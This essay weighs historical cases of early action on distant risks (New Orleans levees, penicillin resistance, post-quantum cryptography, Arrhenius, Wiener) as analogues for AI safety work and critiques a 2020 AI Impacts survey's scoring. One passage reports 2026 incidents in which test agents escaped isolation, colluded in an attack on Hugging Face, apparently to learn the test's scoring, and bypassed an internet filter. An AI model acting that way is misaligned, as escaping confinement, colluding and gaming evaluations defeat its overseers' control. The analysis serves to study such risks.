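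Katrina provided ample feedback, but the government responded by lowering its standard for flood protection. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reports that Congress paid for protection against a storm expected once in 100 years, because this was enough to qualify the city for federal flood insurance. The old standard had been a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years. Feedback gives people the chance to correct a mistake, but they may still choose a quicker and cheaper option.

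The severity of Panama disease is hard to rate. This fungus threatens the Cavendish, the variety that makes up the vast majority of banana exports. According to AI Impacts, Costa Rica's banana exports earned enough in 2014 to cover 40 per cent of its bill for imported food. Losing the crop would be a national disaster there but an inconvenience in Europe. The rating matters for the comparison because severity changes how people behave. Governments may spend more to prevent a global catastrophe than to save a crop, but they can't safely learn how to prevent one by failing a few times. A mild case can therefore lead us to underestimate funding for AI preparation and overestimate the chances to learn from failure.

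### From few successes to probable failure

The second premise of the argument for pessimism is that very few successful efforts have had the features on Berger's list. Even if that is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Let $W$ mean that an effort works and $F$ that it has all six features. Then

$$\Pr(W\mid F)=\Pr(W)\times\frac{\Pr(F\mid W)}{\Pr(F)}$$

The argument moves from the premise that few successful efforts had the features ($\Pr(F\mid W)$ is small) to the conclusion that few efforts with the features succeed ($\Pr(W\mid F)$ is small). This inference requires knowing $\Pr(F)$, the share of all efforts, including the failures, that had the features.

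Suppose that people made 1,000 efforts to head off distant problems, that 300 worked, and that only 3 of those 300 had all six features. If 10 of the 1,000 efforts had all six, then 30 per cent of those 10 worked, the same rate as for the whole group. If 200 had all six, only 1.5 per cent of them worked. The second premise is true in both cases, but only the 1.5 per cent rate is bad news for AI safety.

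We should also expect any combination of six features to be rare. If each feature were present in a third of all efforts, independently of the others, only one effort in 729 would have all six. Successful efforts with all six would then be very hard to find, even if the features did not make success less likely.

AI Impacts looked for failures as well as successes in its 2020 survey and found no clear example of either. This is some evidence that few people made attempts, rather than that many tried and failed. The evidence is not strong, because a researcher spent about half an hour on each lead, and the leads came from internet searches, acquaintances and a bounty. Such a search would probably miss people who worked on a distant problem for years and got nowhere.

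If the record contains almost no clear attempts, we can't use it to estimate how often they succeed. The formula for estimating the chance of another success from past ones gives one half for zero successes in zero cases, which is the estimate we started with. The case for pessimism then depends on the reasons in the table's right-hand column, which vary in strength. Low feedback is plainly a handicap in almost any kind of work. Starting early risks producing a plan that doesn't suit the circumstances, but it also leaves time to win over scientists and to try again.

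The reasons also overlap. Work that begins decades ahead usually begins before most scientists are concerned and usually gets little feedback at first. A sceptic who treats earliness, low concern and low feedback as separate weaknesses of the same effort may be counting one difficulty three times.

### AI preparation in 2015 and in late 2026

The first premise, that AI preparation has all six features, was nearly true when Grace assessed it in 2015. People expected outcomes without precedent, such as universal unemployment or government by machines, and it was not obvious that governments already knew how to use the right policies. AI researchers rarely led the work. The arguments were speculative, and most of the effort concerned events more than fifteen years away. The exception was specificity, because Grace thought that basic research in decision theory would be fairly valuable even if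 AI posed no danger, though specific methods for containing a dangerous system would not.

Scientific concern about AI is no longer low. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind current AI. LeCun did not sign. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports that he still regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

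A survey gives a better idea of opinion than a list of famous names. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but even a considerable bias of that kind would leave far more concern than Berger had in mind.

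Feedback has changed nearly as much. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked.

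*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September the company had another failure to learn from, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run.

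In 2020 AI Impacts noticed that even cases which seemed to lack feedback turned out to have some. It suggested that feedback might be abundant in most situations, in which case AI researchers could expect it too, or that AI might be a rare exception. The incidents of 2026 support the first explanation for present systems, because developers tried to confine their agents, learned within weeks that they had failed, and could then try something else.

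Escapes by today's agents provide feedback about the risk from much more capable ones only if a theory connects the two, as physics connects carbon dioxide to the climate. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory for AI agents. A fall in the number of known escapes could mean that the barriers have improved or that the agents have become better at hiding. Researchers now get good feedback on escapes by today's agents but still very little on the risk from more capable ones.

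It has also become unclear whether AI preparation counts as early action, because forecasts for general AI fall on both sides of October 2041, fifteen years from October 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the forecasts listed in July 2026 were October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

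The gap is partly due to definitions, because the institute asked about systems that outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a demanding standard. Even so, someone planning AI safety work today has to allow for an event that may be two years away or twenty-five. The planners of the New Orleans levees faced a similar range, but they could base their estimate on a long record of storms, and AI forecasters have no comparable record.

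Novelty and complexity have declined less. Researchers can now experiment on the kind of system that worries them, so the prediction that capable agents would evade controls no longer rests on abstract argument. Concluding that this evasion would lead to a global catastrophe still takes a long chain of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and no past event shows what to do about them. Specificity has declined more, because much of the work on controlling agents would be worth doing even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Companies that sell agents need them to stay within their permissions in any case. Severity has not changed, since the feared outcome is the same.

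These changes make the Asilomar conference a closer analogue for AI safety in 2026 than it was when Grace studied it in 2015. It was a weaker match then mainly because eminent biologists were worried and the risks were immediate. Eminent AI researchers are now worried too, and at least some of the risks have arrived. Efforts that began in isolation are still the better comparison for judging the work of 2013. Berger's argument likewise applies more strongly to that early work than to anything a safety researcher might begin today.

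### Features missing from the list

Berger's features mostly concern how hard it is to know what to do, which was the right emphasis for a project that began with that question. But people may know what to do and still not do it. The House of Representatives' report on Katrina, *A Failure of Initiative*, describes the flooding of New Orleans as a well-known and repeatedly documented danger. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees, had a written plan for draining the city after a flood.

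The construction still ran well over schedule and budget, which none of the seven features would have led anyone to expect. In 1965 the engineers expected it to take about 13 years and cost $85 million. By 1976 the completion date had slipped from 1978 to 1991 and the cost had risen to $352 million (Claims Journal, 2008). By 1982 the cost had reached $757 million.

The omission affected which cases the project kept. AI Impacts considered Patterson's campaign and the hotline between Washington and Moscow poor examples, partly because their main obstacles were political and their solutions fairly simple. It had a similar doubt about the Iran nuclear deal, which took difficult negotiation but apparently no complex prediction. Yet these are some of the most useful cases in the survey for someone who thinks AI safety now depends on getting companies and governments to cooperate.

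Commercial pressure is the most obvious feature to add to the list. Companies that profited from leaded petrol opposed Patterson for years, and AI developers likewise stand to lose money by delaying a product. Commercial incentives can also encourage caution. Grace found that biotechnology firms followed the Asilomar guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most academic laboratories, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. But she also reports that Paul Berg, the conference's chief organiser, thought the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. Companies may accept safety rules for their work more readily than restrictions on doing it at all.

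The number of actors matters most when a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint. If each of $n$ laboratories keeps to an agreement with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep to it is $p^n$. With $p$ at 0.95, this is about 60 per cent for ten laboratories and less than 1 per cent for a hundred. One refusal largely ended Szilárd's campaign to keep nuclear research secret, as MIRI notes. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the biologists of 1975 reached a voluntary consensus partly because their field was small. Real laboratories influence one another, so the calculation is too pessimistic where most of them respect a common norm and too optimistic where one defection gives the rest an excuse to defect.

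Rivalry between states can lead reluctant actors to defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, every party would prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Many people think AI development has this structure, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that he does not believe everyone wants to slow down and feels forced to race. As an employee of an AI developer, he has an interest in how people see the race, but he was hardly making excuses for the industry, since he also thinks humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as it could.

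The disagreement affects which past cases are relevant. If the parties are caught in a dilemma, the relevant cases are those in which rivals escaped one by making an agreement that each side could verify. If some of them want to race, verification is not enough, and the relevant cases are those in which someone changed a rival's aims or made the rival stop racing.

The ability to verify compliance should be a separate feature in the comparison. Inspectors can weigh uranium and visit the plants that enrich it. They could also count advanced AI chips and find the large data centres that house them. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy and run elsewhere, and counting the chips in a building doesn't tell an inspector what they are computing. Nuclear agreements are therefore a reasonable guide to limits on AI hardware, but a much poorer one to rules about how a company trains its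 models or what it lets its agents do.

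## How cases are selected and scored

Ranking past cases by how well they match AI preparation requires judging how strongly each shared feature is present and how much it matters, as well as listing the features. For example, the Swiss had to plan their fortresses long before any invasion, while the biologists at Asilomar faced a less familiar danger. Deciding which case is the better match means weighing the need for early planning against the unfamiliarity of the danger.

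Rick Korzekwa made these judgements for the 2020 survey by AI Impacts. He spent about half an hour on each of twenty leads and rated it from 0 to 10 on how well each of the seven features described it. A high rating for feedback means that people had little of it. He then combined the ratings into a score for what the survey calls prescience, and scored Szilárd and Asilomar the same way for comparison. The score measures how closely a case resembles AI preparation, not whether the effort worked.

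### What the score measures

The score is a weighted average. Write $Y$ for years in advance, $F$ for lack of feedback, $C$ for complexity of prediction and $N$ for novelty, with $V$, $L$ and $P$ for severity, low scientific concern and specificity. Then

$$\text{score}=\frac{20Y+10F+5C+3N+2V+2L+2P}{44}$$

Years in advance and lack of feedback together account for 30 of the 44 units of weight, or 68 per cent. An effort that began twenty years ahead and rated 9 for lack of feedback, but only 3 on everything else, would score 7.36, higher than any case in the survey.

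Korzekwa calculated the rating for years in advance from a curve that gives 2.75 for zero years, 7.1 for ten and 9.6 for twenty. Someone who acted on the day a threat appeared would therefore still gain 1.25 points. The long expected wait in New Orleans shows why giving time so much weight is hard to defend.

| Case | Score | Promise for further research | Korzekwa's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Szilárd* | 7.24 | – | Comparison case |
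| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | 7 | Promising |
| Open Quantum Safe | 6.80 | 5 | Promising |
| Nordic Gene Bank | 6.74 | 4 | Threat could already strike |
| Preparing for solar storms | 6.74 | 5 | Promising |
| Fukushima nuclear plant | 6.74 | 5 | Threat could already strike |
| Swiss Redoubt | 6.60 | 2 | No complex search for a solution |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | 6 | Promising |
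| Panama disease of bananas | 6.12 | 5 | Promising |
| WIPP, a nuclear waste store in New Mexico | 6.02 | 4 | None given |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 | 3 | Dubious prediction |
| Year 2000 problem | 5.76 | 4 | Easy to fix late |
| *Asilomar conference* | 5.70 | – | Comparison case |
| Cold War civil defence | 5.29 | 3 | Threat could already strike |
| Preparing for a religious apocalypse | 4.88 | 2 | Dubious prediction |
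| Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 | 4 | Threat could already strike |
| Iran nuclear deal | 4.18 | 4 | No complex prediction |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 3.90 | 3 | Response to an existing problem |
| English reforms of the 1800s | 3.89 | 2 | Response to an existing problem |
| Clair Patterson | 3.74 | 2 | Response to an existing problem |
| US–Soviet missile gap | 3.22 | 2 | Response to an existing problem |
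| PQCrypto conference, 2006 | Not scored | 4 | Too little information after 45 minutes |

The survey's text differs from its table in small ways. The text gives the missile gap a score of 3.0 and Asilomar 5.6, and its count of cases rated 5 or above for further research is one higher than the table's. The average score of 5.6 given in the text is correct only if Szilárd and Asilomar are included; the other nineteen cases average 5.5.

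The published weights may also be incomplete, because they list seven features and the survey seems to have used eight. Ratings for lack of feedback averaged 3.8, so cases lost an average of 6.2 points on that feature. According to the survey, this would lower an unweighted average by 0.77, which is 6.2 divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives 0.89. An eighth feature with a weight of 2 would explain both the 0.77 and the 1.35 points that the survey reports cases losing on feedback in the weighted score. Years and feedback would still carry about two thirds of the total weight.

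The uncertainty in the scores matters much more. Korzekwa gave each case a best guess, a low estimate and a high estimate, and expected that several hours of research would lead to a score between the low and high estimates four times in five. On average, the high estimate was 80 per cent above the low one. For a case with a best guess of 6, that means a range from about 4.3, just above Hurricane Katrina's score, to 7.7, which is higher than Szilárd's. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.2 points for an average case. The standard deviation of the nineteen scores is 1.3, so a typical error is nearly as large as a typical difference between cases.

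Even these ranges may be too narrow. Korzekwa combined the uncertainties as if errors about different features were independent. But he based all the ratings for a case on the same half hour of reading, so one misunderstanding could raise several of them together. If the errors were equal in size and always moved in the same direction, the range would be nearly twice as wide.

AI Impacts (2020) itself calls this a "shallow survey" in its review of that year's work. It is useful for deciding what to study next. For that purpose, the highest-ranked cases need the most checking, because errors in a case's favour make it more likely to rank highly.

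### Fleming's warning about penicillin

Antibiotic resistance was the first new lead. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, ended his December 1945 Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), with a story about a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat. Mr X takes too little to kill the bacteria but enough to make them resistant. He infects his wife, penicillin fails to cure her, and she dies. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* quotes a similar warning that Fleming gave in the *New York Times* that June.

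AI Impacts says, without giving a source, that the warning came more than twenty years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria. Fleming's lecture refutes this, since he said that small doses could make microbes resistant in the laboratory and that "the same thing has occasionally happened in the body".

Other researchers had published evidence before him. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, who later shared Fleming's prize, found a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that made an enzyme able to destroy penicillin. *The Silent Pandemic* reports that a penicillin solution lost all its effect after three hours at body temperature with an extract of the bacteria, while an identical solution without the extract kept its full strength. In 1942 two researchers in Boston reported resistance in bacteria from patients. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in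 New Antibiotic Development* identifies these as four strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infected wounds.

Resistance soon became common. *A resistant culture* (Gilbert 2007) reports that a single resistant strain caused about half the staphylococcal infections of surgical wounds at a Sydney hospital in 1946. In 1947 the bacteriologist Mary Barber found resistance in 30 of 100 patients in London, according to King's College London. *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* (Chambers 2001) estimates that a quarter of hospital strains were resistant about six years after the drug's introduction in 1941.

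The mistake inflated the score considerably. Assume that Korzekwa entered twenty years in advance, which gives a rating of 9.6. Since resistant infections already existed when Fleming spoke, the rating should be 2.75. The corrected score is

$$7.11-\frac{20\times(9.6-2.75)}{44}=4.00$$

Antibiotic resistance falls from first to fifteenth among the nineteen scored leads, just above the Moscow–Washington hotline. It had ranked first almost entirely because of the date. Its weighted average on the other six features was only about 5.

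Fleming should be scored as responding to an existing problem, because the survey treats Clair Patterson that way even though he too expected the problem to grow. Someone could defend a higher score by saying that Fleming was worried about resistance in people's homes, which came later. Chambers estimates that a quarter of strains outside hospitals had become resistant 15 to 20 years after the drug's introduction, or 11 to 16 years after the lecture. A warning ten years in advance would score 5.97, and one sixteen years in advance would score somewhat higher.

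Fleming was right that resistance would spread but largely wrong about where it would begin. He feared that ignorant people would buy penicillin in shops, but resistant staphylococci first became common in hospitals, where doctors chose the dose and colonised staff helped to spread the bacteria. Fleming advised using enough penicillin, while Chambers recommends reducing bacteria's exposure to antibiotics, often by not using them at all. A planner in 1945 who acted only on the story of Mr X might have restricted sales in shops and neglected hospital wards.

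Doctors also had plenty of feedback, as AI Impacts suspected, because a laboratory could test whether penicillin still killed the bacteria from a patient's wound. Time's *Cooling the Hot Staph* reports that by late 1957, 88 per cent of the staphylococcal cultures at London's Hammersmith Hospital were resistant. Barber's team then barred doctors on seven wards from using penicillin and seven other antibiotics unless they could show that one of these drugs was clearly the best for the patient.

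Outside hospitals, nobody collected the same information systematically. Doctors assumed that staphylococci there were mostly still vulnerable to penicillin, and some experts recommended the drug against them as late as the early 1970s. Yet a Danish study published in 1969 had found that 65 to 70 per cent of strains from outside hospitals were resistant, based on samples from 1957 to 1966. Doctors could have learned of the resistance earlier, but for years few people tested for it.

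### The other promising cases

The survey calls six cases promising but describes only five at any length. The sixth is apparently the PQCrypto conference, which it mentions alongside Open Quantum Safe. Both concern post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody had built one, so the cryptographers were preparing for a novel threat that might be decades away.

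Their work has advanced a good deal since the survey. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three post-quantum standards, after a public competition opened in 2016. By then, browsers and messaging services had begun to use the new methods, although no known quantum computer could break the old ones.

Researchers in the competition also got feedback without waiting for a large quantum computer, because they attacked each other's designs with ordinary computers. In 2022 they broke two leading candidates, Rainbow and SIKE. The attack on SIKE took about an hour on a single processor core. Such attacks show which defences are weak today, but not when a large quantum computer will exist or what new attacks it might make possible.

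This makes post-quantum cryptography a good analogue for the technical side of AI safety, in which researchers test defences against attacks they can already carry out. It is a poor analogue for work without expert support, because a national standards body took charge of post-quantum cryptography. The number of years in advance is also uncertain, as it was for Fleming. The threat has already begun for a secret that must last thirty years, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists.

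The score for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, depends heavily on whether the treaty relied on a complex prediction. AI Impacts says in one place that perhaps it did not, and in another that it seems to have needed a complex prediction about technology and geopolitics. Changing the complexity rating from 3 to 7 would raise the treaty's score from 6.14 to 6.59, almost level with the Swiss Redoubt. Deciding between the two views would require finding out what the negotiators expected to happen without a treaty.

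For solar storms, the survey could not establish which actions people took, when they took them or whether they were working. Actions against Panama disease are better documented. Growers tried to slow the fungus, while researchers looked for fungicides and for varieties to replace the Cavendish banana. Korzekwa thought the arrival of the fungus was a distinct future event for farmers on continents it had not reached. It had already reached Latin America, where Colombia confirmed it in 2019.

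### Why remembered cases mislead

Better scores would not solve the problem of how cases are selected. When Muehlhauser and Sinick published their examples in 2013, a reader objected that many were famous because someone had been prescient or had made an impact, so the ratio of successes to failures among them was "almost meaningless". Another reader compared a list of successful predictions to ten coin flips that someone had picked because they all came up heads. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and asked what selection effect the objection assumed.

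A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases we know of are not a fair sample of those that happened. Suppose people made 1,000 early efforts and 10 per cent succeeded. Historians remember 90 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures. They will know of 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half the efforts they remember will be successes. In general, if $r_S$ is the chance that a success is remembered and $r_F$ the chance that a failure is,

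$$\frac{\text{remembered successes}}{\text{remembered failures}}=\frac{\text{all successes}}{\text{all failures}}\times\frac{r_S}{r_F}$$

The last fraction, which is 9 in this example, answers Sinick's question. If it were 2, a record in which half the cases were successes would imply a true success rate of one in three, and if it were 20, about one in twenty. Nobody has measured this fraction for early action on distant risks, so the reader was right that we can learn very little from the raw ratio.

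One participant said that choosing Constantinople as a capital and building its defences was perhaps the most successful case in human history of targeted action on distant events. Constantine the Great picked a site that was easy to defend, and the city survived for centuries. But many rulers have fortified their cities, and we are much less likely to think of the ones whose walls fell in the first siege. We would need to know how many of these failures there were before drawing a lesson from Constantinople.

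Failures can also be memorable. Participants in the same discussion mentioned the bunkers that Albania built against an invasion that never came, and William Miller, an American preacher who predicted in 1833 that Christ would return ten years later. Dull failures, in which a few people worked on a problem for some years and stopped, are the most likely to be forgotten.

Prevented disasters create a bias in the opposite direction. When an early effort succeeds completely, nothing happens, and people may conclude that there was never any danger and count the warning as a false alarm. Suppose that half of the 100 successes were like this, and that historians remember 10 per cent of those but 90 per cent of the other successes and of the 100 failures. They will then know of 50 successes and 90 failures, so successes make up 36 per cent of the record instead of half. Some people will also make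 the opposite mistake and credit an effort with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. Only evidence about what would have happened without the effort can correct these mistakes.

The most severe cases are missing for another reason. No one could have recorded a disaster that killed everyone, so every threat to human survival in the historical record is one that people survived, and this would be true however large the threats had been.

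Selection might also explain why the 2020 survey found feedback in every case, with none rated above 7 for lack of it. Even the Swiss, who had only one chance to deter an invader, could learn which weapons and tactics worked by watching other countries' wars. AI Impacts bases the idea that AI is a rare exception on arguments that AI control has to work on the first try, rather than on the twenty cases. It does not consider that efforts without feedback may be harder to find, because the people in them can't tell whether they are making progress and the efforts leave little for a historian to write about.

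### Comparing successes with failures

The reader who called the ratio almost meaningless added that systematic differences between successes and failures could still be interesting. Epidemiologists make the same kind of comparison between people with and without a rare disease. Suppose 60 of the 100 successful efforts and 180 of the 900 failures had good feedback.

| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
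|---|---|---|---|
| All efforts with feedback | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| All efforts without | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Remembered efforts with feedback | 54 | 18 | 75% |
| Remembered efforts without | 36 | 72 | 33% |

The remembered success rates are far too high, but the odds of success with feedback are six times the odds without it in both the full record and the remembered one. The bias towards success cancels out of this ratio because it is equally strong with and without feedback.

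The comparison also fails if historians are more likely to forget failures in one group than in the other. Suppose they remember only 5 per cent of the failures that had no feedback, because the people involved never learned that they had failed. The 72 in the table then becomes 36, and feedback seems to multiply the odds of success by three instead of six.

Political scientists face the same problem when they explain rare events such as revolutions from a few cases. Many start from two methods that John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, we take cases with the same outcome and look for the one circumstance they share. In the method of difference, we take two cases that have different outcomes but are alike in every other respect except one, and conclude that this one difference caused the outcomes to differ. Comparing the Hammersmith wards before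 and after Barber's restrictions comes close to the method of difference. But if nurses also began to wash their hands more carefully, we could not separate the effects of the two changes.

Mill himself thought that his methods would not work in politics, where an outcome can have several causes and no two countries differ in only one respect. Chance is a further difficulty. Take two efforts that are identical in every relevant way, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. The probability that one succeeds and the other fails is

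$$2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$$

In two such pairs out of five, anyone using the method of difference would look for a cause that does not exist. There are also too few cases. Seven features that can each be present or absent allow 128 combinations, so a survey of twenty leads has no examples of most of them.

The method of agreement is also weak when people apply it only to successes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes examined the claim that repressing labour unions helps growth. Researchers had reached this conclusion by selecting fast-growing economies in East Asia, whose governments had repressed unions. When she included developing countries that had grown slowly, the connection largely disappeared.

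Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba turned the lesson into a rule in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). Researchers who want to know what causes an outcome should not choose cases by that outcome, and a sample in which every outcome is the same can't reveal a cause at all. They may choose cases by a possible cause. For example, a researcher who collects early efforts that had little feedback, before learning how they ended, can directly estimate how often such efforts succeed.

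A researcher can learn a lot about how one successful effort worked by following how each step led to the next, as critics of the rule argue, but this does not provide a success rate.

AI Impacts followed the rule in part by looking for cases with the features of AI preparation, whatever their outcome. But it still depended on cases that its researchers and their friends remembered or that turned up online. A safer procedure is to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known and trace every entry on it. The organisers of the cryptography competition published such a list of the 69 designs they had accepted in 2017, so anyone can count how many have failed since. Funders of AI safety research could publish similar lists of the projects they support.

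A study that includes failures must also choose which ones to compare. A desert town that has no flood wall and has never flooded is useless as evidence about flood walls. In *The Possibility Principle* (2004), James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed that a case in which the outcome did not occur should be included only if the outcome was possible there. In practice, researchers include a case if at least one suspected cause was present, unless something else made the outcome all but impossible.

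If the outcome of interest is an early effort that reduced a real danger, the failure of the New Orleans levees is useful for comparison because the storms were real and better walls would have kept out more water. Miller's followers are not a useful case, however long they had to prepare, because the event they expected was not going to happen.

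## When a prediction is good enough to act on

Miller's date for the return of Christ was wrong and also a bad basis for action, but these faults don't always go together. A family is sensible to insure its house against fire, even though the fire usually never happens. A gambler who bets his savings on number 17 acts foolishly even if he predicted the number correctly.

A prediction is correct if what it describes happens. It is reasonable if the forecaster's confidence matched the evidence available at the time. It is useful if someone acting on it can expect a better result than their best plan without it would give. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was, leads people to treat correct predictions as reasonable ones. Four cases from the 2013 list show that a prediction can have some of these qualities and lack others.

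### Where Arrhenius and Wiener went wrong

Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, was trying to explain the ice ages in 1896. He calculated how much heat carbon dioxide traps and found that each doubling of the gas raises the temperature by about the same amount:

$$\Delta T=S\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

Here $C_0$ and $C$ are the concentrations before and after, and $S$ is the warming from one doubling. Climate scientists still use this relation. Arrhenius put $S$ at 5 to 6 °C in 1896 and at about 4 °C in a popular book of 1908. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2021 was 3 °C. In Muehlhauser and Sinick, Muehlhauser quotes a draft's claim that Arrhenius came within 2 °C, which is true of his 1908 figure but not quite of his 1896 one.

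Arrhenius included the most important indirect effect of extra carbon dioxide on temperature, although Sinick thought he had mostly ignored such effects. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and Arrhenius allowed for this by assuming that relative humidity would stay constant.

His contemporaries still had good reasons for doubt. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported that when he passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide, removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation the rest absorbed. This suggested that the atmosphere already blocked as much as it could. Sinick was inclined to discount Ångström as the less accomplished scientist, but that doesn't explain what was wrong with the experiment. It didn't account for heat escaping to space from the thin, cold upper air, where extra gas still matters. Other scientists expected the oceans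 to absorb whatever people emitted. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess didn't show until 1957 that the chemistry of sea water limits how much it can take up.

Arrhenius was much less accurate about what people would do. He expected a large rise in carbon dioxide to take thousands of years at the 1896 rate of coal burning. People now emit more than twenty times as much each year, and the concentration has risen by about 45 per cent in 130 years. He also looked forward to the change, because he expected milder weather and better harvests in cold countries. The German chemist Walther Nernst even suggested warming the planet by setting fire to coal seams that were not worth mining. The physics was correct, but as Sinick noted, acting on it in 1900 by burning more fuel for humanitarian reasons would probably have done more harm than good.

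Wiener's mistake about automation was similar. He was one of the leading experts on automatic control, and factories did adopt it, but he expected the workers it displaced to find no other jobs. Sinick was unsure whether Wiener had made a prediction that events could refute, but he made one in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He estimated that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become widely used and would then cause far worse unemployment than the 1930s had seen. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, whereas the annual rate never reached 7 per cent between 1950 and 1970.

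Wiener could have found evidence against his forecast when he made it. Farming had shrunk from about 40 per cent of American employment in 1900 to about 12 per cent in 1950, and most of the people who left the land had found other work. So his forecast was less reasonable than Arrhenius's, as well as less correct.

Wiener's warning might still have been useful to someone who chose the right response. He wanted the unions to lobby against replacing workers with machines. He got little response in the mid-1940s, but in 1949 he reached Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, who took more interest. Such lobbying would have been a costly mistake unless Wiener was right. In 1955 Reuther's union won payments from Ford for laid-off workers, probably for reasons that had little to do with Wiener. These payments help in any slump, so they would have been a sensible response to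 his warning even for someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance of coming true.

In 1960 Wiener also warned that people might give a machine a purpose they did not really want and be unable to stop it in time. Researchers have since recorded many AI systems that followed the letter of their instructions but defeated the purpose. The warning was specific enough about what could go wrong that a researcher in 1960 could have used it to choose a problem. But Wiener gave no date or probability, so a planner could not have used it to decide when to begin or how much to spend.

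### Predictions that begin with "if"

*The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources to see what would follow from different assumptions. In the main run, growth continued as before and ended in collapse before 2100. Many readers, including Sinick, took this for a forecast. Sinick also supposed that the book had overlooked that a plentiful resource might replace a scarce one.

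When Sinick read the book, he found that it discussed substitution at length. It argued that even with unlimited resources, growing production would bring growing pollution, and that clean-up might not keep pace because each further cut in pollution costs more than the last. Sinick now thought that both critics and admirers had misrepresented the book, and he was impressed by how carefully it qualified its claims.

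Sinick's second verdict was a little too generous. *The Limits to Growth* claimed, with some confidence, that growth would stop within a century unless the system underwent major changes. Sinick also thought that the book made no policy recommendations. It contained no draft laws, but it urged readers to aim for a stable population and a stable stock of capital, and in its model, starting in 2000 was too late.

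Whether a conditional prediction is correct and whether the event happens are separate matters. Let $G$ mean that growth continues unchecked and $K$ that collapse follows. Then

$$\Pr(K)=\Pr(G)\Pr(K\mid G)+\Pr(\bar G)\Pr(K\mid \bar G)$$

Suppose that collapse is 90 per cent likely if growth continues and 5 per cent likely if it doesn't, and that growth has a 40 per cent chance of continuing. The overall chance of collapse is then 39 per cent, so a future without collapse would not refute these estimates. A government deciding whether to restrain growth has little use for the overall figure. It needs the 90 and 5 per cent figures, because the difference between them is how much restraint would reduce the risk of collapse.

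Conditional predictions are also hard to check early. In 2008 the researcher Graham Turner argued that events so far had matched the book. Vipul Naik, whom Sinick consulted, pointed out that a model's predictions can be modest for the near future but bold for the distant future, in which case its early success is poor evidence for the bold ones. Gaya Herrington's comparison with newer data, published in 2020, supports his point, because one of the two scenarios that fitted best ends in collapse and the other in a milder decline.

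### How surprising Three Mile Island was

WASH-1400 is easier to test because it gave a rate. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led this study of American reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team estimated one accident that damaged the reactor core for every 20,000 years of operation. In March 1979, when the plants had run for only about 500 years between them, around half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At the stated rate, the chance of at least one such accident by then was

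$$1-e^{-500/20{,}000}\approx 0.025$$

At the stated rate, the chance of an accident in 500 years was 2.5 per cent, so the accident was surprising but not impossible. How far it should have changed people's minds depends on the alternatives they had considered. At ten times the stated rate, the chance was 22 per cent, nearly nine times as high. Someone who had been 90 per cent sure of the stated rate, and had given the other 10 per cent to the higher one, should have considered the two rates about equally likely after the accident.

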